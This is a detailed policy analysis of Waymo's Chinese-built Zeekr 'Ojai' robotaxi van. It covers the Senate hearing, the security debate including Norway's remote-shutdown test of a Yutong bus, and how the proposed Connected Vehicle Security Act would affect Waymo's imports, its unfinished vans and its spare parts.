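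The Polestar and Volvo decisions do not settle the argument, because the department was not deciding whether an American company may complete a Chinese van, and it gave no public reasons that someone could apply to that case. The decision against Polestar confirms that a company's ownership can keep its cars off the US market wherever it builds them. This is consistent with Waymo's reading of the rule but does not test it.

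Volvo's authorization helps Waymo slightly more. The department allowed a company that Geely controls to sell fully connected cars, so it evidently does not regard every link to Geely as disqualifying. A van whose connections Waymo controls would seem to pose less of the risk that the ownership prohibition addresses. But the department may have relied on safeguards specific to Volvo, and Waymo could not use an authorization issued to another company.

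If the bureau decided that some of Zeekr's remaining software was covered, Waymo would need its own authorization for the 2027 Ojai. Polestar's experience suggests that Waymo could not count on getting one when planning its fleet. It could wait more than a year, receive encouraging signals and still be refused without a public explanation.

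## The security dispute over a Chinese-built base vehicle

The Ojai can comply with the connected-vehicle rule and still worry people who distrust any Chinese-built car. If Waymo describes the van accurately, leaving out Zeekr's connectivity removes the easiest way for a Chinese company to collect data from it or control it remotely. This offers less protection against tampered parts or software, and none against dependence on a Chinese supplier. Outsiders must also rely on Waymo's own account for most of this.

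### The Senate hearing

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 4 February 2026. The committee's notice, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), also lists witnesses from Tesla, an industry association and the University of South Carolina. Much of the hearing concerned road safety and whether Congress should pass a national law on self-driving cars.

When Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, asked Peña about China, Peña said that Waymo supported the connected-vehicle rule. Moreno asked how that was possible when the company planned to import cars made by a Geely subsidiary. "It seems like you're getting in bed with China," he said, according to *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), an unofficial transcript of the broadcast. He called the plan a "very backdoor way of bypassing the connected vehicle rule", meaning a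 legal loophole rather than a hidden way into the van's software.

Peña replied that the Geely vehicles "have no smarts, no connectivity", that Waymo installs its own driving system in America, and that "we don't share any information whatsoever". He added that a stable supply of vehicles lets Waymo grow faster and so helps the United States keep its lead over China. Moreno called this "completely ridiculous". The transcript does not name Moreno as the speaker, but SFist (2026) attributes the lines to him, and a press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno confirms that he questioned Peña about Chinese vehicles.

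Both men overstated their case. Moreno said that Chinese-made cars are "currently not allowed to enter the market", but an importer may bring one in if it pays the duty and the car meets the technology rule. Peña said the van has "no smarts", which cannot be literally true of a van that can be driven, so he presumably meant it has no self-driving computers.

The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing* reports that Moreno's fellow Republican senators Eric Schmitt and Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, raised concerns that self-driving cars could become roving data collectors for China.

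### The critics' case and Waymo's reply

The case against the van is partly about what China could require of Zeekr, whether or not Zeekr receives any data today. Eleanor Bogue points out in the Washington Examiner's *Keep Chinese autonomous vehicles off the road* (2026) that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires companies and citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services. Geely's chairman, Li Shufu, sits on the national committee of a political advisory body linked to the Communist Party, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Waymo Renames Its New Driverless Cars*. His seat does not show that the party decides what goes into Geely's cars, and the intelligence law would apply to Zeekr even if he did not hold it.

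Under such a law, the Chinese government could order Zeekr to hide a transmitter in a part or alter software, and Waymo might never find out. Waymo may also need Zeekr's spare parts and software fixes for as long as it runs the vans, so the risk would continue after they were delivered. American regulators have done little visible checking. Each order also sends money to a carmaker that critics say grew with Chinese state support.

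Some critics make claims that their evidence doesn't support. Bogue writes, without giving evidence, that much of Waymo's camera, lidar and radar technology "comes directly from Zeekr", which contradicts Waymo's account. John Mac Ghlionn, in Blaze Media's *Who makes the Waymos flooding American streets?* (2026), calls the robotaxis "mobile intelligence machines". He quotes Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator and former CIA analyst, who said she knew what she "would do with that data" at the Pentagon. But by his own account, Slotkin was answering a question about Chinese self-driving vehicles, whereas an American company runs the Ojai's self-driving system and collects its data.

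Waymo replies that the danger comes from the equipment that collects and transmits data, and that Waymo controls this equipment. Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) describes the Waymo Driver as "designed and manufactured in Silicon Valley". In it, Peña warns at length about Chinese competitors but never mentions Zeekr or Geely.

Waymo was more direct when the Washington Free Beacon asked about a letter that Senators Marsha Blackburn and Gary Peters sent to Geely and other Chinese carmakers in September 2024. The senators warned that China could use cars' sensors to map American infrastructure and track people's movements. Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher said that the company shared these concerns, but that the risks arise from Chinese-developed self-driving and connectivity technology. He said Waymo develops and installs in America "the technology that collects data and makes our vehicles autonomous."

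Whether this reply is good enough depends on the risk in question, because a missing modem affects data collection, remote control, sabotage and economic dependence differently.

### Data collection

Robotaxis collect a lot of data regardless of who builds them. Peña told the committee that a Waymo vehicle has about 29 cameras, some of them inside. That figure must refer to the older Jaguars, since the Ojai's system has 13. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, called the amount of data such a fleet could collect "staggering". Peña said Waymo does not share personally identifiable information and gives recordings to the police only under a valid legal order.

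Leaving out Zeekr's connectivity addresses the most obvious worry, that Chinese law could force Zeekr to hand over images from the van's cameras. Waymo's cameras send the images to Waymo's computers, and the images leave the van over Waymo's connection. Zeekr has no link of its own through which to receive them, so it has none to hand over.

The parts Zeekr supplies may still store some information. Controllers in electric cars commonly record data such as battery temperatures and fault codes, and Zeekr could obtain these records if Waymo returned a broken part or asked for help with a repair. The records would reveal far less than video of a street or a passenger.

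Taken literally, Peña's "any information whatsoever" rules out even this kind of sharing, but he was answering a hostile question in a few seconds, and a carmaker usually needs fault data to investigate a defect. His remark appears to be the closest Waymo has come to saying publicly that Zeekr has no access to rider or sensor data, though he did not specify which data he meant. Teicher's statement is more careful, but it covers only who develops and installs the technology, not who may see what it records.

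A hidden transmitter could send data despite the missing modem, but it would need power, an antenna and a network to connect to, and its signals could reveal it. A device that occasionally reported the van's location would be much easier to conceal than one that sent video, which would also need its own camera or access to Waymo's cameras.

Removing Zeekr's connection also does not protect the data that Waymo holds. A spy who broke into Waymo's servers could take recordings from the whole fleet, including the Jaguars, without help from the factory in Ningbo.

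### Remote control and the Norwegian bus test

The best public evidence on remote access to a Chinese-built vehicle comes from Norway. In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old electric bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. A photograph published by Newsday dates the test to 14 August.

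Ruter tested the buses inside a mountain at Sandvika, near Oslo, to isolate them from the outside world. Ruter called the project "Lion Cage", according to Bus-News. The testers asked whether the buses could send out pictures from their cameras, and whether the manufacturer could reach the systems that make a bus run.

The testers found no way for the cameras to transmit images. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the cameras had no internet connection. But the Yutong bus had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, that let the manufacturer update its software and diagnose faults. This gave Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so "in theory" it could stop the bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus could not receive updates over the air. Changing its software required a physical connection, according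 to ScandAsia.

Ruter's account of the test describes access that would let Yutong turn the buses off remotely. It does not describe anyone stopping a bus this way, or any misuse of the connection by Yutong. News reports made the result sound more dramatic. An article in Fortune (2025) said the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off".

The test shows that an ordinary maintenance feature can give a manufacturer power over a vehicle long after the sale. It cannot show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones in general, because the two buses differed in age as well as origin, and a newer Dutch model might also accept updates over the air.

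The Ojai should not have this weakness. Yutong's access depended on a mobile connection, and Waymo says the base vehicle arrives without a connection to outside networks. In that respect it resembles the Dutch bus, which Ruter dismissed as "not that interesting". As the Romanian SIM card shows, who can use a connection matters more than where its parts come from, and in the finished Ojai that should be Waymo.

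Ruter's remedy is harder to apply to a robotaxi. The Yutong bus's systems were largely separate, and the critical ones had only one outside connection, so Ruter could isolate them easily. Ruter is also adding a way to delay incoming signals so it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. A robotaxi is much more tightly integrated, because the system that controls its brakes and steering must also communicate with Waymo. The experts in the Norwegian test expected the danger to grow as buses gained driver assistance and autonomy, and they wanted protections in place before then.

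The finished Ojai still has a connection to the outside, and its security depends largely on how well Waymo protects that connection. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about hacking, Peña answered that Waymo's safety-critical systems are "protected from external connections", so nobody can break in and drive the car remotely. He said he knew of no case in which someone had gained access to the fleet's data or controls.

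Waymo's cars can request guidance from the company's remote assistants in uncertain situations, though Peña said that the assistants do not drive them. Some of the assistants work in the Philippines, which Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, criticised as a safety and cybersecurity risk. His criticism applies equally to Waymo's Jaguars, which are built in Austria.

Ruter's experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese software-update platform that Yutong and other companies use, which the provider has since fixed. Such weaknesses might let an attacker exploit a manufacturer's connection without the manufacturer's knowledge. For the Ojai, the equivalent target would be the system Waymo uses to update its own software.

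### Sabotage through parts or updates

Somebody in Ningbo could sabotage the van without a connection to it, by altering the software in a battery or brake controller before the van shipped so that the controller would fail on a certain date or after a certain distance. Without a modem in the van, nobody in China could later choose when to attack or target a particular van, but a hidden short-range receiver could let someone nearby trigger the failure.

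Software updates create a similar opening after delivery. Zeekr's 2025 recall included a software fix, and the van will probably need others. If Zeekr cannot send an update directly, someone must install it by cable or send it through Waymo's systems. Waymo could then examine the update first, as Ruter plans to do for its buses. Waymo does not appear to have said whether it does this.

Such an examination would catch some problems but miss others, because suppliers often deliver software in a form that people cannot easily read, and a deliberate flaw can look like a mistake. The connected-vehicle rule offers little help because it probably does not cover most of the software in the battery and brakes. Spare parts need the same examination, since a controller that arrives in 2028 could differ from the one it replaces.

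Backup systems reduce the danger. Peña told the committee that redundancy is important when systems fail, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. A second braking system would help if one faulty part stopped working, but it would help less if the same supplier had put the same flaw in both systems.

None of the critics has produced evidence that Zeekr tampered with a van, and Geely would have strong commercial reasons not to. If thousands of vans had the same hidden flaw, Waymo would have many chances to find it, and its discovery could ruin Geely's business in Europe and Volvo's in America. Those reasons are reassuring in peacetime, but a Chinese government preparing for war with the United States might care much less about Geely's sales and would need the flaw to work only once.

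### Economic dependence

Removing Zeekr's connectivity does not make Waymo less dependent on Zeekr. Peña told Blackburn that Waymo likes "a stable supply of vehicles" and that supply-chain problems affect it. He gave Moreno the same reason for buying from Geely. But that supply is stable only while China allows the exports and the United States allows the imports.

Vans already in America would keep running if the trade stopped, at least until they needed a part that only Zeekr makes. Tyres would be easy to replace, but a battery pack or door built for this van might not be. Waymo has not published how many spare parts it holds or whether other companies could make them. Once the Hyundai Ioniq 5 is ready for passengers, it would give Waymo another source of new cars but would not help it repair an Ojai.

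Moreno objected more broadly to "giving a natural market to a Chinese company", and others add that the company had unfair help. Mac Ghlionn writes that Zeekr grew quickly with state backing through two investment funds, Yuexiu and Xin'an, and that it abused subsidies to inflate its sales. If subsidies let Zeekr sell vans for less than they cost to build, American factories would struggle to match the price.

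The tariffs already address much of this objection. The duty on each van exceeds its estimated price, which should more than cancel out any plausible subsidy. The foothold is also small, at a few thousand vans in a country that buys roughly 16 million new vehicles each year. Zeekr does gain revenue, and it gains experience in meeting American safety standards, which it could use if the market ever opened.

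Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, made the industrial argument more gently than Moreno. He supports self-driving cars but wants American workers to build the vehicles and their sensors. He told Peña that he was "glad that you're moving away from this partnership" with China. Peña neither confirmed nor corrected this, and replied that Waymo builds its driving system in America and uses a variety of vehicles. Peters may have been thinking of the Hyundai. Waymo was not moving away from Zeekr in the short term, since most of the known vans arrived in 2026.

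The senators and Peña were partly defending different industries. Peters and Moreno were concerned about American car factories. Peña testified about who will supply the world's self-driving systems, and said that the largest fleets after Waymo's belong to Chinese companies. A ready supply of Chinese vans could help Waymo outcompete those companies without helping car workers in Michigan or Ohio.

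### Who has checked the van

Neither Waymo's testimony nor its critics' articles mention an independent inspection of an Ojai's electronics. Waymo or the government may have arranged one privately, but no results are public. Fix's question about who is checking therefore remains unanswered, though the lack of a published inspection is not evidence that Waymo's claims are false.

Waymo cites one outside audit. Peña told the committee that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited Waymo's safety-case programme and found that it met industry standards. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The audit examined how Waymo builds and manages these arguments, and did not search the van from Ningbo for hidden radios or altered software.

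Federal oversight of vehicle safety was also under strain. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had lost a quarter of its staff and its automation office had only four employees at one point in 2025. The agency works to prevent crashes, not espionage, but it is the federal body most likely to investigate a suspicious brake failure. The connected-vehicle rule relies mainly on companies' own declarations and records.

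Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor at the hearing, said that self-driving companies are in effect asking the public to trust them, and that capable, well-funded officials need to test the companies' reasons. He was talking about safety, but his point applies equally to security.

The Norwegian test suggests how to start. Ruter had a Yutong bus and could test it inside a mountain without relying on Yutong's assurances or a new law. Waymo could let an independent laboratory test a few of its thousands of Ojais. The laboratory could record every radio signal the vans emit, identify each controller and examine its software. It would need to choose the vans itself, because a supplier or an owner could remove anything suspicious beforehand. It would also have to repeat the work after major software updates, because an earlier inspection would provide little information about code added later.

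## The bill that would ban Chinese-built vehicles

The Connected Vehicle Security Act would end imports of the Ojai from 1 January 2027. The existing rule restricts cars based on who supplied their connectivity and self-driving software. The bill would ban the Ojai because it is built in a Chinese factory, so installing American technology in Arizona would no longer be enough. Vans that already carry passengers could probably continue to do so. The bill's effect is hardest to determine for vans that have reached America but do not yet have the Waymo Driver.

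### From introduction to the House floor

Bernie Moreno, the Ohio Republican who clashed with Waymo's safety chief in February, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Senate bill on 29 April 2026. Below, "April text" means the bill's original wording, the *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The House version, H.R. 8730, followed on 11 May.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 22 July, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). ASA's *Senate Commerce Science and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026) describes two amendments, one to request a report on replacement airbags in used cars and one to make technical changes. Senator Bernie Moreno's office (2026) called the approval unanimous, but the committee used a voice vote, which does not record how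 each senator voted.

The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill needed to be narrower and would require substantial revisions before it could become law, according to *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026). One likely reason was the bill's effect on established carmakers. *Un accord bipartisan permet à la Chambre de voter sur l'interdiction* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the committee's version would have barred sales by any company more than 15% Chinese-owned, wherever it built its cars. That could have applied to Mercedes-Benz, which is just under 20% Chinese-owned.

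The bill then waited for a full Senate vote. On 24 September, while China's leader Xi Jinping was visiting Washington, a Republican and a Democratic senator pressed for that vote on the Senate floor (Roll Call's *Vote on Chinese car imports bill sought as Xi meets with Trump* (2026)).

On 2 December, Moreno, Slotkin and two House members from Michigan, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Debbie Dingell, announced what they called a deal in principle. Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026) reports that Moreno expected the House to act first and the Senate soon afterwards. On 8 December, Evertiq's *USA röstar om förbud mot kinesiska bilar* (2026) reported that the House would vote the next day.

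House leaders chose a fast procedure that limits debate but requires a two-thirds majority, or 290 votes if all 435 members vote. Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* cites a Politico report that the bill has enough support. Time is a greater obstacle, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the Senate has not passed the same text by then, the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress.

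President Trump would also have to sign the bill. In September he said he would accept Chinese companies building vehicles in the United States, which the bill would largely prevent. But his remark gives little reason to think he would favor importing vans from Ningbo.

The House has also been working on a broader package, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act. A draft from May includes provisions on tyres, driver technology and the right to repair cars. The ban awaiting a House vote is in a separate bill, H.R. 8730, so Waymo's imports do not depend on whether the package passes.

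### Why the sponsors want more than the existing rule

The sponsors' case is mainly economic. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Moolenaar promises to protect American manufacturing from China's "predatory trade practices". Dingell, who had objected to Volvo's authorization, cites subsidies and slave labour. Slotkin said in a statement that millions of jobs were at stake.

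Supporters point to Europe, where Chinese brands took 14.6% of new car sales in September, up from 10.7% in the second quarter, according to Stumpf. They fear American carmakers would lose market share just as quickly if Chinese companies became established in the US.

They also make a security argument. Moolenaar calls Chinese-made vehicles "rolling data collection devices", and CBS News' *American automakers urge Congress to ban Chinese vehicle sales in the U.S* reports that a carmakers' group warned that such cars can send data to Beijing. Waymo says it installs and controls the equipment that collects data. This addresses the security argument but not the economic one, because leaving out a modem doesn't help car workers in Ohio.

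The economic argument has some force even for a fleet as small as Waymo's. The most obvious replacement for an Ojai is a Hyundai built in Georgia, so a ban could move the work of building several thousand vehicles from Ningbo to the United States. The tariffs have not done this, because Waymo evidently considers the van worth the duty.

The bill has unusually broad support from industry and labour. IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026) lists the United Auto Workers, the Teamsters, other unions and an association of parts suppliers among the bill's backers. General Motors praised the committee's vote, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents GM, Toyota, Volkswagen, Hyundai and others, praised the December agreement. These companies would gain from keeping Chinese competitors out, so their support is weak evidence about the security risk. In May, several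 carmakers asked to work with lawmakers on the details.

American buyers would bear part of the cost, because a ban would shut out cheap, well-equipped cars that are popular in Mexico. According to EconoTimes, the Congressional Budget Office found that the Senate version would impose costs on private companies, but the office could not estimate them.

### How the April text treats a disconnected van

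Under the April text, a vehicle counts as connected if it "is designed, manufactured, or originally equipped to communicate" by wireless methods. This applies "regardless of whether such capability is enabled, disabled, or removed" when the vehicle enters the country, so a company could not avoid the ban by removing a Chinese car's modem.

The bill's wording doesn't clearly cover the Ojai. Zeekr seems to build the van without a network connection, so Waymo could argue that there was never any "capability" to disable or remove. But Zeekr designed the van to become a robotaxi, which needs a connection, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that the van is "designed" to communicate even though Waymo adds the equipment later.

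The bill's ban covers any connected vehicle whose country of origin is China, "without regard to whether" the vehicle carries restricted Chinese software or hardware. Removing that technology before import, or installing it only afterwards, would not exempt a vehicle. Waymo would therefore lose the main defence it has under the existing rule.

The bill defines a vehicle's country of origin as the country where it is made, or one whose government has jurisdiction over the company that makes or supplies it. The Ojai's base vehicle is Chinese by both tests. The bill would also ban vehicles "designed within" China. Engineers developed much of the van in Gothenburg, Sweden, so this is the only provision under which the Swedish connection might have helped Waymo if the van were not also built in Ningbo.

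Waymo could not get the van through the port by arguing that it manufactures the finished robotaxi in Arizona, because the van is still entirely Zeekr's product when it arrives. The April text also applies to vehicles that a company has "renamed, rebranded, restructured, or altered to circumvent the prohibition". Waymo renamed the van Ojai three months before Moreno introduced the bill, so the new name is hardly evidence of evasion, but the clause would make it risky to redesign the van just to escape the ban.

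### What the December agreement changes

According to EconoTimes, the latest House text would stop "covered entities" from making, importing or selling motor vehicles "primarily designed or manufactured" in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would also apply to vehicles from a "foreign entity of concern", a term other American laws use for companies under the control or jurisdiction of those governments.

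If EconoTimes has reproduced the terms exactly, two changes matter to Waymo. The ban would apply to "motor vehicles", not only connected ones, so whether the van could communicate on arrival would not matter. It might also cover a vehicle designed by a Chinese-controlled company, even if the company's engineers worked in Sweden.

Waymo could argue from the word "primarily" that an Ojai is no longer a mainly Chinese product once it has American sensors, computers and software. But outside estimates put the $38,000 van at 60% to 66% of the finished vehicle's cost before duty, so Waymo would need to persuade a regulator to count the value of its software as well. Even then, the argument would not help with the import, because the van enters the country before the American equipment is added.

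The definition of "covered entities" could matter more, because an American importer might escape the ban if the term included only Chinese-controlled companies. Such a narrow definition seems unlikely in a bill meant to keep Chinese vehicles out altogether. In its report, the Senate committee also expects the bill to affect vehicle manufacturers and component suppliers generally.

The table compares the April text with press accounts of the December agreement.

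| Provision | April text | Latest House text, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ban, from 1 January 2027 | Connected vehicles that originate in China or are "designed within" it | Motor vehicles "primarily designed or manufactured" in China or by a foreign entity of concern |
| Chinese share that bars a manufacturer | More than 15% | 20% or more through 2029, then 15% or more |
| Chinese connectivity and self-driving software | Banned from 1 January 2027 | Banned from model year 2027 |
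| Chinese connectivity hardware | Banned from 1 January 2030 | Banned from 1 January 2030 |
| Minimum civil penalty | The greater of $1.5 million or five times the transaction's value | The same amounts; EconoTimes does not call them a minimum |
| Permission to depart from the ban | Authorization after a risk assessment and notice to Congress | Waivers for individual companies |
| Expiry | None | 15 years after enactment, with possible five-year extensions |

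*US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026) describes the prohibitions as phased in from January 2027. The phasing applies mostly to technology, with the hardware ban starting three years after the software ban. Waymo would get no extra time, because the vehicle ban comes at the start.

According to headlines, the ban would last until at least 2042. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, 15 years from signing would be December 2041, so the 2042 date is probably 15 years from the day the vehicle ban begins. St-Pierre gives 14 years, which does not match the other accounts. Either term would outlast any Ojai now on the road. The Commerce Department could also extend the restrictions for five years at a time if it certified that national security still required them.

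### Ownership limits and waivers

The ownership limits are a compromise over companies such as Mercedes-Benz, whose Chinese shareholders include the state-owned carmaker BAIC and Geely's chairman, Li Shufu, according to Evertiq. A 20% threshold would allow Mercedes to keep selling cars until the end of 2029, after which it would need a waiver or a smaller Chinese shareholding. The compromise partly answers Cruz's complaint that the bill is too broad, though he is not among the four lawmakers who announced the agreement.

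The compromise does not help Waymo. Waymo's known foreign investors are from Abu Dhabi and Singapore, so the ownership limits should not apply to Waymo itself. They would apply to Zeekr, which Geely controls, and no plausible threshold would exempt a company with a Chinese majority owner. The ban would still cover the van even if Zeekr built it in the United States.

A waiver is the clearest legal route to further imports, but the April text sets demanding conditions. The Commerce Department would have to consult four other departments and find "clear and convincing evidence" that the vehicle posed no undue risk of data theft or remote control. It would also have to rule out a risk to "the integrity of the industrial base". Congress would then have 60 days to pass a resolution blocking the decision.

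To address concerns about data and remote control, Waymo could cite its use of its own connectivity. The industrial test would be harder to meet, because every Ojai is a vehicle that an American factory did not build. Waymo could reply that a few thousand vans cannot harm an industry that sells millions, and that American robotaxi companies are also part of the industrial base. It would have to make that case in public, since the department would have to list the products it authorized and, where possible, explain why they were safe. The decisions on Volvo and Polestar, by contrast, were confidential.

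The April text would keep authorizations granted under the existing rule in force until January 2032, unless the department withdrew them. This would benefit Volvo, but Waymo has no publicly known authorization.

It is less clear how waivers would work under the December agreement. St-Pierre and Evertiq both describe them as being for individual companies and mention them in connection with the ownership limits. If waivers apply only to those limits, they could exempt Mercedes without allowing any vans from Ningbo.

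### Ojais already in service

Neither version, as drafted or reported, would clearly require Waymo to take its existing Ojais off the road. The April text bans "importation, manufacture, sale, resale, or introduction into interstate commerce", and the December version reportedly bans making, importing and selling. Waymo will have completed all of those steps before the ban begins for any van it imported, equipped and put to work in 2026.

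When the sponsors introduced the bill, Senator Bernie Moreno's office described it more broadly in a press release, saying it would prohibit the "import, sale, and operation" of vehicles made in China. The word "operation" does not appear in the April text's vehicle ban, and a court would normally give far more weight to the text than to a press release. Still, the press release suggests that at least one sponsor might be unhappy if thousands of Ojais were still operating in 2030.

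The bill could still reach Waymo's vans if running a robotaxi service counted as selling them. The existing rule defines a sale to include "other commercial operations", and the Commerce Department might try to read the new law the same way. But the bill's April text defines resale and leaves "sale" undefined, which favours the ordinary meaning, and Waymo sells rides while keeping the vans.

The April text also includes a more explicit route, which would let the Commerce Department prohibit specific transactions that pose an "undue or unacceptable threat". These can include the "use" of a connected vehicle. The department would have to issue regulations and notify the companies concerned. Existing Ojais would therefore be lawful by default, but a future administration could act against them without a new law from Congress.

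### Unfinished vans already in the United States

Waymo had far more vans in the United States than in service during 2026, and it has not said how many still lack the Waymo Driver. The import ban cannot affect vans already in the country, but it is unclear whether Waymo may turn those without the Driver into robotaxis after 1 January 2027.

The argument against Waymo is that finishing the vans counts as "manufacture". The existing rule treats adding a self-driving system to a connected vehicle as a manufacturing operation, and the Commerce Department would administer both that rule and the bill. If it interpreted the bill the same way, every van completed in Mesa after New Year could be a newly manufactured vehicle of Chinese origin.

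Waymo could reasonably reply that Zeekr manufactured the vehicle in Ningbo and that Waymo merely equips it, much as a taxi firm fits a meter. Customs law already treats the base vehicle as a finished car, and Waymo or its supplier has presumably paid duty on it as one. The taxi comparison understates what Waymo does, but the April text does not specify when adding equipment counts as manufacture.

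"Introduction into interstate commerce" raises a similar problem. If a van first enters commerce when it begins carrying passengers, Waymo could not start using a van in 2027. If it enters commerce when it travels from the port in California to the plant in Arizona, that step is already complete. EconoTimes's summary of the House text omits the phrase. If the House has dropped it, the case against the unfinished vans depends mostly on the meaning of "manufacturing".

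The exemption for older vehicles might also help Waymo. The existing rule exempts vehicles from model years before 2027 from its software and ownership restrictions. Under the April text, "any exclusion or exception" in that rule would also apply to the bill's prohibitions, at least until the department began reviewing it in 2030. Waymo could therefore argue that its 2026 vans would be exempt from the new ban.

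The weakness of this argument is that the existing rule never banned vehicles for being built in China, so it contains no exception to such a ban. Applying the old exemption to the new prohibition would also let companies import 2026 models after the date Congress meant imports to stop. This reading is arguable, but Waymo would be unwise to rely on it without a ruling. Press accounts also do not show whether the clause is still in the December text.

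The penalties make a wrong guess expensive. Five times the value of a $38,000 van is $190,000, so the larger figure of $1.5 million would apply, about 31 times the duty on the van. If each vehicle counted as a separate transaction, the penalty for 100 vans would be $150 million, almost as much as the estimated duty on all 3,200 vans in the August count. A violation would count again each day it continued.

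Waymo can reduce this risk by finishing as many vans as possible before the ban begins. Under the April text, it could also ask the department for a binding ruling, which the department would have to issue within 45 days. The procedure would not have to be in place until 1 January 2027, so an answer might not come before mid-February. A cautious company would pause work on the remaining vans until then.

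### Imports after 1 January 2027

Waymo could not import new vans from Ningbo unless it obtained a waiver or turned out not to be a "covered entity". The ban would apply even though the vans lack connectivity, and even if Waymo paid the 127.5% duty. It would also cover vans under an existing contract with Zeekr, because the April text makes no exception for orders placed before the ban.

A van would also have to arrive in time, and a ship that left Ningbo in the second half of December might arrive too late. The April text uses the definition of importation in American drug law, which covers bringing an article into the country even if customs law does not yet treat it as imported. Waymo therefore could not safely leave vans in a foreign-trade zone and complete the customs paperwork later.

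The April text allows American companies to import banned vehicles "for the sole purpose of testing and evaluation". Waymo appears to meet the conditions on nationality and ownership, so it could bring in a few vans to test new equipment or investigate a fault. It could not use them to carry paying passengers, and free public rides would be doubtful too, since their purpose would not be testing alone.

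Waymo said in September that it would comply if the bill became law. The statement commits the company to little, since it would have to comply anyway, and leaves open how Waymo interprets the ban for vans awaiting equipment. But it suggests that Waymo was not planning to risk its American business by defying the law or relying on a clever reading of it.

### Spare parts

Under the April text, Waymo could keep its existing Ojais running, but it would have to follow the rules on parts from 2030. The vehicle ban does not apply to replacement doors, windows or suspension arms. The hardware ban covers connectivity equipment, and the April text extends that category to two items that do not normally communicate with anything outside the car.

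The bill's April text brings back the electronics that monitor and manage a battery, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had left out of the existing rule. EconoTimes reports that the latest House text also covers certain battery electronics. The April text also covers airbags, their inflators and seatbelt systems. EconoTimes does not list this safety equipment for the House text, so the House may have removed it.

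The April text exempts hardware imported to repair vehicles from model years before 2030. Every Ojai that Waymo could import before the ban would qualify, so Waymo could replace a battery pack or an airbag with a Chinese part throughout each van's life.

Press accounts of the December agreement do not mention whether the repair exemption remains. Without it, Waymo could lose access to new Chinese battery electronics in January 2030, when a van that entered service in late 2026 would be just over three years old. If the van has a working life of five years, it would have to run for about two more years without new supplies of these parts. Waymo could buy spares in advance, but batteries deteriorate in storage and nobody can predict exactly how many spares a fleet will need.

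Software fixes are probably less of a problem. The ban on Chinese software covers programs that directly enable connectivity or self-driving, so it should not affect updates to battery or brake controller software. The April text omits the existing rule's exclusion for firmware, but its clause preserving older exclusions should have the same effect. The Commerce Department could still prohibit particular updates or repairs, since the text lists both among the transactions the department may restrict.

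### What Waymo could use instead

Waymo could first draw on the vans already in the United States. If imports reach the projected 5,000 by the end of 2026 and Waymo is allowed to finish all of them, its fleet would grow to about 8,700 vehicles, including roughly 3,700 Jaguars. That is about twice the size of its October fleet. The actual total would be lower because some vans are test vehicles and some Jaguars will wear out.

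If Waymo could use only the vans it had equipped before New Year, it would have much less room to grow. Denver and San Diego, where it launched with only Ojais, would have to share that limited supply with other cities. The legal meaning of "manufacture" could therefore determine whether Waymo can turn a few thousand parked vans into robotaxis.

The Hyundai Ioniq 5 is the best long-term replacement for the Ojai. Hyundai is South Korean and builds the car in Georgia, so the bill's vehicle ban should not affect it. The Ioniq 5 uses the same sixth-generation Waymo Driver as the Ojai, which should shorten testing. Hyundai's factory was designed to build 300,000 vehicles a year, far more than Waymo needs, so production capacity is unlikely to be the main constraint.

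The Ioniq's readiness is a more serious constraint. The car was still in testing in September 2026. California's review of paid rides in the Ojai took seven months. Even if Waymo applied in January 2027, a review of the same length would last until about August. Waymo could launch the car sooner in states that require fewer approvals, such as Arizona or Texas, and move Ojais to California.

The agreed volume is uncertain too. When Waymo and Hyundai announced their partnership in October 2024, they mentioned a significant number of cars over several years, but neither company appears to have published a firm order. Hyundai would have more bargaining power if Waymo could no longer buy from Zeekr. The Ioniq is also an ordinary passenger car, without the flat floor and wide doorway that attracted Waymo to the van.

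Waymo could also send new Zeekr vans to other countries, and it has plans for London and Tokyo. Neither the bill nor the American duty would apply to vans sent there. Britain's ordinary duty on imported cars has been 10%, which would raise the cost of a $38,000 van to $41,800, compared with $86,450 in the United States. Japan has charged no duty on imported cars.

The April text has no exception for vans that a company imports to equip and re-export, so Waymo could not bring vans for overseas cities through Mesa. It would need a plant abroad, and would probably prefer one outside China to keep control of its self-driving system. Zeekr might also have to adapt the van for London and Tokyo, where people drive on the left.

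Sending new vans directly abroad would make more sense than exporting the ones already in America. Waymo would not recover the Section 232 tariff on the vans already in America, and it needs them there until the Ioniq is ready. With new vans abroad, Waymo could keep every Ioniq for its American cities.

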